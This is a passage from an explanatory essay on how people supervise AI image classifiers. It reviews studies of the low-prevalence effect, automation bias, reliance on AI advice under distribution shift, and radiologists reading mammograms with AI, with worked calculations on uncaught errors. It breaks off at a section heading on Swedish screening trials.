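As a model improves, its mistakes become rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things even without a machine's help. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues described the low-prevalence effect, in which people are more likely to miss a target the less often it appears in a series of pictures. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets when they appear in 10 percent of pictures or fewer. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, gives the usual explanation that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner.

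If a model's error rate falls from 20 to 5 percent of images, its supervisor may miss a larger share of the errors because they are rarer, even if he trusts the model no more than before.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets using millions of trials from a game in which players screen airport luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players found these items in 27 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time.

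A drop that large can cancel the benefit of rarity. An item that is in 100 of 10,000 bags and goes unnoticed 8 percent of the time gets through in eight of them. An item that is in only 15 bags but goes unnoticed 73 percent of the time gets through in about 11. These frequencies are the cutoffs for the two groups, so an even rarer item would get through less often. The rare items may also have been harder to see for other reasons.

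The game also suggests that people adjust to how often each kind of target appears, not just to how often they see any target. If so, people who often see a model fail in familiar ways may still miss an unfamiliar failure. For example, a factory inspector who sees the model mistake shadows for cracks every day, but sees a reflection cause an error only once a year, would probably stay alert to shadows and miss the reflection.

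Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Having two people search together did not help, nor did forcing people to slow down. The only method that worked was to insert bursts of frequent targets and tell people whether they had been right, but this also led to more false alarms. Later work suggests that this method mostly helps people find the kinds of target they see during the extra trials. A factory could therefore plant mistakes to keep its inspectors alert to known problems, but it cannot plant a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of.

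Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem, since some misses are hasty key presses that people correct if they get the chance. Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In prevalence-induced concept change, which Cox contrasts with the low-prevalence effect, people widen their idea of what counts as a target as clear examples become scarce. An inspector who did this would start rejecting correct answers from the model. Cox studies the role of feedback in both effects. Feedback is often missing in real use, because nobody tells the inspector about a crack he overlooked.

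The timing of mistakes probably matters as well. If the factory's lighting changes for a whole day, mistakes become common and the inspector may become alert again after noticing a few. He gets no such reminder when a strange part appears only once a month.

### Experts and more extensive automation

Most participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers with little at stake, and researchers still disagree about whether professionals behave the same way. Much of the argument concerns what Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call the lumberjack effect (the higher the tree, the harder it falls). On this view, the more of a task a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails.

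A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies found that more automation was associated with better performance in routine conditions (average rank correlation 0.51), but worse performance after the machine broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). The second figure comes from only nine of the studies. The trade-off was steepest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. So a vision model that tells an inspector to reject a part may be riskier than one that only highlights a possible crack.

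These studies varied how much the machine did, not how often it was right, so they are indirect evidence about robustness. A more robust classifier may do the same job as the old one, but the results become relevant if a manager responds to its better scores by giving it more of the inspector's work.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the idea with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and it improved their situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening in the plant).

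Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because a valve in the plant failed to close while the automated system helping the crews kept working. They also objected that each condition had only eight crews and that the awareness measure partly reflected general knowledge of the plant. They added that the crews' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect.

The point about the valve is the strongest, because a crew can cope well with a broken valve and still miss a mistake by the system advising them. But it does not establish that experts are vulnerable. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis included few studies of real operators in complex settings, and they leave the question open. The evidence from driving is also unsettled. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes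 earlier findings as mixed, with some studies showing many more glances away from the road and others not.

### When checking less makes sense

People who check a reliable system less may be using their attention well. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because people make mistakes with computer support for many different reasons. An inspector may miss a crack because he trusts the model too much, or because the model has drawn his attention to another part of the picture. Training him to trust the model less would help only with the first problem.

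*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reports calculations in which the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation was the same however reliable the automation was. In earlier experimental data, people using automation whose reliability stayed high monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

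A simpler calculation shows why it can make sense to check a good model less. Suppose a check takes one minute and always finds a mistake, and a mistake that gets through takes ten minutes to repair. If the model is wrong 20 percent of the time, checking an answer saves two minutes of repairs on average, so the inspector should check them all. If the model is wrong 5 percent of the time, checking saves only half a minute of repairs on average, which is less than the minute the check takes.

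Now suppose the model is wrong about 60 percent of unfamiliar parts. Checking one of those saves six minutes, so the best policy is to check only the unfamiliar parts. But the inspector may not be able to recognise them if a change that looks trivial to him affects the model's accuracy. If he can't recognise them and they are rare, checking nothing can still be sensible, since the average error rate stays low.

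The argument for checking less is therefore sound when all mistakes do about the same amount of harm and the inspector can estimate the average error rate well. It is much weaker when an unfamiliar mistake could injure someone, or when the inspector's estimate comes from months in which nothing unusual happened.

### When greater robustness does harm

A short formula shows when relaxed supervision cancels the benefit of a better model. Let e be the model's error rate and m the share of its errors that people miss. The rate of uncaught errors is then

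U = e × m

If an improved model lowers the error rate from e₁ to e₂ and the share missed rises from m₁ to m₂, the overall result is worse only if

m₂ / m₁ > e₁ / e₂

An invented example shows what this can hide. Suppose 95 percent of a model's inputs are familiar and 5 percent are unfamiliar. A more robust version lowers the error rate on familiar inputs from 20 to 5 percent, but both versions get 60 percent of unfamiliar inputs wrong. The overall error rate falls from

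0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 60% = 22%

to

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.75%

Suppose people also relax, so that the share of errors they miss rises from 30 to 60 percent. The table gives uncaught errors as a percentage of all inputs.

| Inputs | Old model, 30% missed | Robust model, 60% missed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5.70 | 2.85 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| All | 6.60 | 4.65 |

Uncaught errors fall by almost a third overall but double on unfamiliar inputs. A manager who tracked only the total would see a clear success. The total would get worse only if people missed more than about 85 percent of the robust model's errors (6.6 / 7.75 = 0.85).

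That threshold depends on unfamiliar inputs being rare and all errors being equally serious. If the share of errors people miss still rises from 30 to 60 percent, the robust model does worse overall once more than one input in seven is unfamiliar. With 5 percent unfamiliar inputs, the robust model does more harm if an uncaught error on an unfamiliar input is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as one on a familiar input.

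If robustness carries over to unfamiliar inputs, the model makes fewer errors there, which can offset people missing a larger share of them. If that share doubles, the error rate on unfamiliar inputs has to halve, from 60 to 30 percent, to keep the rate of uncaught errors the same. Actual gains can be much smaller. On ImageNet-D's clip art, for example, robustness training lowered ResNet-50's error rate from 76.0 to 68.4 percent. If a user missed 30 percent of the standard version's errors, missing about 33 percent of the robust version's would cancel that gain.

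The formula leaves out correct answers that people wrongly overrule. A supervisor who intervenes less will probably overrule fewer of these, so the example omits a benefit of relaxed supervision.

The example also assumes that people miss the same share of errors on both kinds of input. They may catch more errors on unfamiliar images if the model's answers are absurd, such as calling an overturned bus a snowplough, and fewer if the images are as hard for people to identify as they are for the model. To find out which is more common, researchers have to give people a classifier's advice on unfamiliar images and count how many of its mistakes they accept.

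## People advised by a classifier on unfamiliar data

Most experiments on AI advice reveal little about how many mistakes people accept on unfamiliar data, because they usually use cases from the same source as the model's training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, point out that this makes the model look better than it should and gives people little chance to contribute. A few studies deliberately include unfamiliar cases, but most of them use text or tables instead of images, and the participants are mainly online volunteers.

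### Reliance on unfamiliar cases

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You’d Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, studied reliance under covariate shift, the kind of shift Schneider and colleagues worked with. They found that people relied on the model more when cases were out of distribution. According to Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, this was because people thought they did worse on those cases themselves.

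Unlike the reason in the 2020 warning, that reason doesn't require any increase in trust. Suppose an inspector thinks he gets 60 percent of strange parts right and has seen the model get 90 percent of ordinary parts right. He mistakenly assumes that the 90 percent also applies to strange parts, so following the model on them seems sensible to him, even if it gets only 50 percent of them right.

Liu and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, using two datasets, and to work out someone's profession from a short biography, using a third. Researchers can create unfamiliar cases by, for example, training a model only on older defendants and testing it on younger ones. On familiar cases, people with the model's advice tended to do worse than the model alone in every task. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, and people with advice occasionally did slightly better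 than the model at predicting reoffending.

A smaller gap doesn't prove that people were good at spotting mistakes. Suppose that in a yes-or-no task people always follow 70 percent of a model's right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, the people's accuracy is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

which is 16 points below the model's. If the model's accuracy falls to 50 percent, theirs is

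0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

and they beat it by 5 points without having changed their behaviour at all.

The results on agreement are more informative. When predicting reoffending, people agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often for unfamiliar defendants than for familiar ones, which counts against the worry about over-reliance. But they also agreed less with its predictions about unfamiliar defendants overall, so they may just have been more sceptical. With biographies, people agreed with the model more on unfamiliar cases. This matches Chiang and Yin's finding, which the defendant results contradict.

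How hard the cases feel may explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that people are more likely to rely on AI when a decision is harder. One of those studies found that reliance depended on how difficult the task felt rather than how complex it was. In another, people looked at the advice for longer on hard decisions but did not agree with it more. In a thesis on AI support for high-stakes decisions, Zhang reports that people are especially prone to over-rely on AI when decisions are challenging and after they have used the system repeatedly.

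An inspector may therefore defer to a model in dense fog, when it is least reliable, but would probably reject a wrong label on a shiny mug if he looked at the mug. In most of these experiments people do look, because they must answer every case. The experiments measure whether people follow bad advice but not whether they stop monitoring, so the results may overstate how alert supervisors would be after months on a production line.

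People can follow bad advice even while looking at the image. In 2020, Suresh and colleagues found that people followed a model's wrong advice about similar-looking animals. When two answers seem plausible, the model's suggestion may be enough to decide between them.

### Trust built on familiar cases

People often form their opinion of a model on cases where it does well. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomised experiments to test whether trust depends on the accuracy that developers state and the accuracy that people observe for themselves. They measured trust by asking people about it and by counting how often people changed their own prediction to match the model's. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, so a model that does well on familiar data could gain the trust of both managers and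 inspectors.

Explaining a system's stated accuracy more clearly may not be enough. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that people who understood the figure better did not necessarily rely on the system more appropriately.

People often don't find out whether a model was right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that reliance then depends on how often the model agrees with people on cases they feel sure about. This suggests one way robustness could lead to undue trust. Suppose an inspector feels sure about most slightly foggy photographs. A fragile model often disagrees with him on these, so he learns to doubt it. A robust model agrees with him, and he may then trust it on unfamiliar parts he is unsure about. This is a prediction from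 Lu and Yin's result; they did not compare robust and fragile models.

A more accurate model can also make a team perform worse if it makes mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one, as Bansal and colleagues described in 2019. Suppose a factory makes 800 pale parts and 200 dark parts a day. The old model makes 10 mistakes on pale parts and 90 on dark ones, so the inspector learns to check only the dark parts. If he finds every mistake on the parts he checks, 10 get through. An updated model makes only 60 mistakes, but 40 are on pale parts, so 40 get through if he still checks only the dark ones.

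The inspector in this example works as carefully as before but misses 67 percent of the model's errors, up from 10 percent. As a result, more errors go uncaught, even though the model's error rate falls from 10 to 6 percent. Developers can look for this problem by counting the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. There are at least 30 in this example.

Test-time adaptation could make this worse, because the model keeps changing while people use it. It can start to perform worse on clean images, as ResNet-50 did, and those are the images on which people had the most reason to trust it.

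### Classifiers with different amounts of noise training

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, came closest to testing how people respond to more robust vision models. Their 135 participants each sorted 192 ImageNet photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. Most photographs had some phase noise, which scrambles the patterns that make up an image. Participants answered on their own, saw a classifier's advice, gave a final answer and then learned the right one.

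The advice came from three versions of VGG-19, an older image network. Classifier A had no training on noisy images and was less accurate than people. Classifier B had a little such training and was about as accurate as people. Classifier C had much more and was more accurate than people. Each participant worked with only one classifier. About half saw its confidence in every category, shown as shades of green, and the rest saw only its top answer. The table shows the effect of displaying confidence.

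| Classifier | Odds of a correct final answer | Odds of switching after advice |
|---|---|---|
| A, no noise training | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| B, brief noise training | No significant effect | 41% higher |
| C, longer noise training | 14% higher | 30% lower |

These effects are modest. If people got 70 percent right without the display, the changes in odds would mean about 64 percent with classifier A and 73 percent with classifier C. The effects are also less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because each group had only 20 to 24 people and the analysis adjusted for the noise level but apparently not for differences between individuals. On average, people improved after seeing the advice whichever classifier advised them, even the one that was less accurate than they were.

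Classifier A also had the worst calibration, so its confidence scores may have misled people, but the study could not separate the effects of calibration and accuracy. For classifier C, Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people who see no confidence scores rely on their general impression of the classifier's accuracy, and so follow it too much even when they are sure of their own answer. This is close to the 2020 warning, but it is a hypothesis, not a result of the experiment.

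Classifier C had also trained on all the noise levels in the test, so the test didn't show how people respond when images are changed in a way the classifier hadn't trained on. No study found so far varies a vision model's score on a robustness benchmark and measures how much people trust the model, let alone how much they trust it on image changes outside the benchmark.

Such an experiment seems feasible. Researchers could give one group an ordinary ResNet-50 and another group a robust one, and have both groups work on blurred and foggy photographs first. They could then add images with unfamiliar changes that both models get wrong. If people using the ordinary model missed 30 percent of these mistakes and people using the robust one missed 40 percent, each group would need to see about 350 mistakes, or ten for each of 35 people, to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.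 In practice the experiment would need more people, because one person's responses to different mistakes are not independent.

### When the display flags every mistake

*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) tested a confidence display under nearly ideal conditions. In the study, 130 people supervised a classifier of cats and dogs. Each round showed 15 labelled images for 18 seconds. Five labels were wrong, and the display marked all five with a yellow border to indicate low confidence. One group saw mistakes on cats and dogs, while the other saw mistakes on squirrels and other small mammals that the model had not learned to classify.

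People corrected an average of 4.57 of the five flagged mistakes on familiar animals (cats and dogs) but only 4.25 on unfamiliar ones, so they missed about 9 percent and 15 percent respectively. The group with unfamiliar animals also spent less time on each correction (9.1 seconds versus 9.6) and rated their understanding of how the model worked more highly.

Harris and colleagues suggest that this group may have become complacent because the model flagged the unfamiliar animals so reliably, though they add that the difference is small and could be due to chance. Some participants wrote that they checked every image regardless of the borders, and one thought that having to do so defeated the purpose of the model.

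Confidence scores would reveal fewer of a real model's mistakes, especially after adaptation that makes the model overconfident. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI was confident. A confident wrong answer may therefore get less scrutiny than an uncertain one. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that telling people how well calibrated the AI's confidence is has both benefits and drawbacks.

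### Warnings on unusual inputs

A system can also warn people that an input is unusual, whatever the model's confidence. *Warnings and Endorsements*, a study of people who adjust an AI's numerical predictions, finds that they correct usual and unusual cases by amounts that are too similar. Suppose a model overestimates the length of a crack by 1 millimetre on ordinary parts and 5 millimetres on unusual ones. Someone who subtracts 3 millimetres every time is off by 2 millimetres on both.

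In the study's first experiment, people who saw a mixture of usual and unusual cases were 143 to 176 percent further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind. In a second experiment, warnings on unusual cases reduced this distance by 35 percent on average. Endorsements, which told people that a case was like the training data, reduced it by 28 percent, and using both reduced it by 49 percent. In a third experiment, the messages still worked when some cases were only slightly outside the range of the training data.

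These are the best results of any remedy here, but they may be hard to reproduce with images. In a table of numbers, software can check whether a value is outside the range of the training data. But every pixel in a photograph of a shiny mug has an ordinary value, so the software has to judge the image as a whole, and it will sometimes be wrong.

Suppose 5 percent of images are unusual, and a detector flags 80 percent of these but also 5 percent of ordinary images. Out of 1,000 images, it flags 40 unusual ones and about 48 ordinary ones, so more than half of its warnings are false. The other 10 unusual images get no warning, and if the system marks unflagged images as safe, people will see those 10 marked as safe.

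A general warning about AI error doesn't require a detector. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments set in a medical context, in which warning people about an AI's errors and biases made them less likely to acquire its biases. But a general warning doesn't identify which images an inspector should check.

### Practice and explanations

Another idea is to let people practise finding a system's mistakes. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried this in *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance*. They asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, in two batches of ten, and the AI was right on eight in each batch. Between the batches, three groups corrected the AI's explanations for eight practice reviews, judged whether its advice was right and got immediate feedback. A control group judged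 the same eight reviews without feedback.

After practising, people were less likely to accept the AI's good advice and no better at rejecting its bad advice. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 38 percent of the time before practice and 30 percent afterwards. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64 percent of the time before practice and 61 percent afterwards. Their average accuracy fell from 67 percent to 63 percent.

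The AI's advice was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of the others, so practice may have led people to underrate it. Participants already underestimated the AI, guessing on average that it was right on fewer than six reviews in ten. Practice may not have caused the whole decline, though. He et al. found no significant difference between the practice groups and the control group in how reliance changed, and participants may have been getting tired, since sessions averaged 51 minutes.

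Explanations have a different limitation. Zhang and colleagues had 200 people choose which of five professions a biography described. Some participants saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. To measure difficulty, the researchers first had people answer without AI and recorded the share, a, who chose the most popular answer. The difficulty was then

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

This is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people are guessing among the five professions. If 60 percent choose the same answer, it is 0.5.

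On easy biographies, the highlights made people less likely to follow wrong advice. The benefit disappeared as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies the highlights may have increased over-reliance. Such highlights seem to help mostly when people could have found the answer themselves. An inspector who is unsure whether a mark is a crack may learn little from seeing the mark highlighted.

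Liu and colleagues also tried interactive explanations, which let people change the details of a case and see how the prediction changed. People predicting reoffending found the AI's help more useful with these explanations, but the combined accuracy of person and AI did not improve. These participants were also more likely to fixate on features such as age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI.

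### Rejecting good advice

People who show algorithm aversion are reluctant to follow an algorithm even when it does better than they do, often after they have seen it make a mistake. Complacency can still be a problem when people rely too little on an algorithm, so aversion doesn't necessarily make over-reliance a minor concern. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The same people put in less effort when the AI was confident.

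In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from GPT-5.1. Three quarters of the advice was correct. People overrode about 28 percent of the correct advice and 39 percent of the wrong advice. As shares of all trials, those overrides were 20.8 percent and 9.7 percent. The first share is larger because there was more correct advice to override, so the gap is weaker evidence of under-reliance than it seems.

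People were therefore somewhat better than chance at choosing which advice to reject, but they still followed about 61 percent of the wrong advice. They both over-relied and under-relied on the advice. They judged 63.9 percent of prices correctly, but would have judged 75 percent correctly by following all the advice. Had their rejection rates for correct and wrong advice stayed the same, they would have been more accurate than the advice only if its accuracy had fallen below about 58 percent, as it might on unfamiliar data.

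Some participants also saw separate AI assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the overall advice more often, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. When the two disagreed, people's decisions did not change. People shown both the separate assessments and written explanations overrode less of the correct advice (23 percent instead of 32 percent), but also less of the wrong advice (35 percent instead of 44 percent). Overall accuracy rose mainly because most of the advice was correct.

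Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that overstating an AI's confidence could improve the performance of people using it, even if its original confidence was well calibrated. This makes sense if people give good advice too little weight. On unfamiliar images, where much more of the advice may be wrong, overstated confidence could persuade them to accept more mistakes.

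## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

Unlike the online volunteers in most experiments on AI advice, radiologists who screen women for breast cancer read mammograms for a living, and a patient may die if they make a mistake. Researchers have also followed more than 100,000 women for two years after a mammogram to find out which cancers the radiologists had missed, which they can't do in a laboratory experiment.

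The X-ray is called a mammogram, and radiologists rate it on a scale called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). The studies below use five of its categories:

- 1: nothing to report
- 2: a harmless finding
- 3: a finding that is probably harmless but needs another look after some months
- 4: a suspicious finding, which usually leads to a biopsy
- 5: a finding that is very likely to be cancer

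According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a BI-RADS category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis. Confusing category 1 with 2 therefore changes little for the patient, while confusing 3 with 4 can determine whether she has a biopsy.

### Wrong suggestions from a simulated AI

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the average percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

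| Experience | Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, and their accuracy was still 37 percentage points lower when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Experience helped most when the AI suggested too high a category. Inexperienced radiologists followed those suggestions significantly more often than the others did.

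The radiologists also gave the wrong category about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was correct. Someone who copied every suggestion would have got 70 percent of the last 40 mammograms right. If the figures for correct suggestions hold for those 40, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62 percent right and the very experienced ones about 71 percent. Like the people judging car prices, the radiologists relied on the suggestions too much in some cases and too little in others.

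The AI was simulated, and the researchers set its error rate at 30 percent, far higher than a clinic would accept. That rate may have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be of a good system, so they could be even more likely to accept a good system's rare mistakes. The opening run of correct suggestions may also have influenced them, but every radiologist saw it, so the experiment can't show what difference it made.

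The comparison also doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms without AI, and matching the exact category is hard. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), trainee radiologists working without AI chose the same category as a panel of experts in only 46.6 percent of readings, but came within one category in 88.6 percent. Some of the mistakes in the 2023 experiment would probably have made little difference to a patient.

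Experience may protect people better on other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as normal in 19 of 30 cases without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 cases both with and without AI.

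### When the software misses a cancer

The wrong advice in these two experiments included false alarms, but software that misses a cancer is the greater danger in screening. Researchers studied this danger well before modern AI with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots using features its designers defined by hand.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers the CAD output for 60 cases. Half the cases were cancers, and the researchers made sure the output was wrong for an unusually large share of these. Another 19 readers saw the same cases without CAD. The readers with CAD found a smaller share of the cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers that CAD had failed to mark correctly.

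An earlier analysis had found that CAD made no overall difference. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* describes how Alberdi's group looked again and found that CAD helped or harmed depending on the reader's ability and the difficulty of the case. These effects had cancelled out in the average.

CAD did no better in ordinary use. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) examined more than 625,000 US mammograms read by 271 radiologists, and CAD improved no measure of accuracy (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening*, 2015). Radiologists who worked both ways found a smaller share of cancers with CAD than without it (England and Jiang, *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved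 accuracy in digital screening mammography*, 2015). The study was not a randomised trial, and people usually blame CAD's technical limitations for its poor results, so the finding can't show how much over-reliance contributed.

Modern AI is better, but readers still find fewer of the cancers it misses than they would without it. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 percent without AI (about ten cancers) to 39 percent with it (five or six).

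The AI had also wrongly marked something in 14 healthy women. On these cases, the readers' median specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21 to 39 percent. One example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* may explain why. The AI gave its false marks scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who saw something suspicious fell from six to two. Readers seem to have taken low scores as reassurance, which helped when the woman was healthy but did harm when she wasn't.

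Cameras recorded the readers' eye movements. On the cancers that the AI missed, their eyes paused 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. This small change seems unlikely to explain why they missed almost half of the cancers they had found before. Many readers may have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless, which would be automation bias in their decisions more than complacency in their attention. But the rate of pauses is weak evidence of where they looked, because a reader can skip one important spot without changing the average much.

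An earlier eye-tracking study supports this second possibility. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists were more accurate with AI, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less time looking at the rest of the breast. This is efficient if the AI has marked the right areas, but any cancer it misses is in the part that now gets less attention.

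*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) offers another explanation of why readers with AI miss cancers. In the study, radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with it. Two radiologists read each case and discussed any that either had flagged. The table compares their final decisions with those of the radiologists who originally screened the women. The figures for the AI alone are based on which cases it flagged.

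| Reading | Cancers found (%) | Healthy women cleared (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61 | 98 |
| Study, without AI | 81 | 67 |
| Study, with AI | 75 | 86 |
| AI alone | 69 | 96 |

The radiologists in the study found more cancers than those who had originally read the mammograms, but also raised many more false alarms, probably because cancer was common in the test and rare in screening. The AI's threshold for flagging a mammogram came from an earlier study, which had set it to match the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening. The AI's verdicts moved the radiologists back towards that specificity. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it.

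After seeing the AI's output, the readers changed 168 individual verdicts from suspicious to clear and only six from clear to suspicious. Of the changes to clear, 111 were right and 57 were wrong because the woman had cancer. The readers were more likely to make this mistake when the signs of cancer were subtle.

A test with a high proportion of cancers may therefore exaggerate the harm that the same AI does in screening, where radiologists already clear most women. The readers in the study by Taib and colleagues also raised many false alarms when working alone, so part of their drop from 71 to 39 percent may have the same cause. They did dismiss cancers, but the size of the drop is a poor estimate of what happens in a clinic.

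### Explanations and reassurance

A heatmap is a coloured overlay that shows which parts of an image most influenced a model. If a model relies on the wrong part, a doctor could in principle notice and reject its answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised experiment with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians used chest X-rays and other information to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail.

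The researchers deliberately biased some of the models that gave advice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted bones, whose density reveals age, instead of the lungs. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed from the 73 percent that clinicians achieved without AI.

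| Advice | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, which could easily be due to chance. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI could be systematically biased against certain groups of patients, so many may not have known what to look for. But knowing more about AI may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, includes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI.

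AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography experiment led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 cases without AI, then with it, then with AI and heatmaps. The researchers secretly moved 30 percent of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before deciding, they followed 36.1 percent of the altered ratings without heatmaps and 17.8 percent with them.

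The heatmaps may have been unusually helpful because the researchers created the mistakes by altering the model's rating. The heatmap presumably still came from the original model, so it may not have matched the altered rating. When a real model makes a mistake, its heatmap shows the features behind that mistake, as in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. The radiologists also had more practice by the time they saw the heatmaps, in the last of three rounds. Jabbour and colleagues' study is larger and randomised, so it deserves more weight on whether heatmaps expose a model's bias.

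AI advice can change how sure readers are without making them re-examine the image. Cîrlig and colleagues had ten trainees rate 223 breasts without AI and, four weeks later, revise their ratings with it, giving a reason for every change. The trainees changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings. In 37 percent of these cases, they said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and in 32 percent, they said they trusted the AI over their first judgment. The rest had other or unclear reasons.

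In another 325 readings, the trainees kept the category and changed only their confidence. Trust in the AI accounted for 83 percent of these changes, and something overlooked accounted for under 6 percent. The share of readings they felt confident about rose from 70 to 81 percent, while exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6 to 47.6 percent.

Most of the added confidence therefore seems to have come from reassurance rather than a fresh inspection. Some of it may have come from repeating the task, because the trainees saw their own earlier answers and no group did the second round without AI. The AI did help with serious findings. Of the breasts that the experts put in category 4 or 5, the trainees put 82 percent in those categories with AI, up from 72 percent, and false alarms did not rise.

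### The Swedish screening trials

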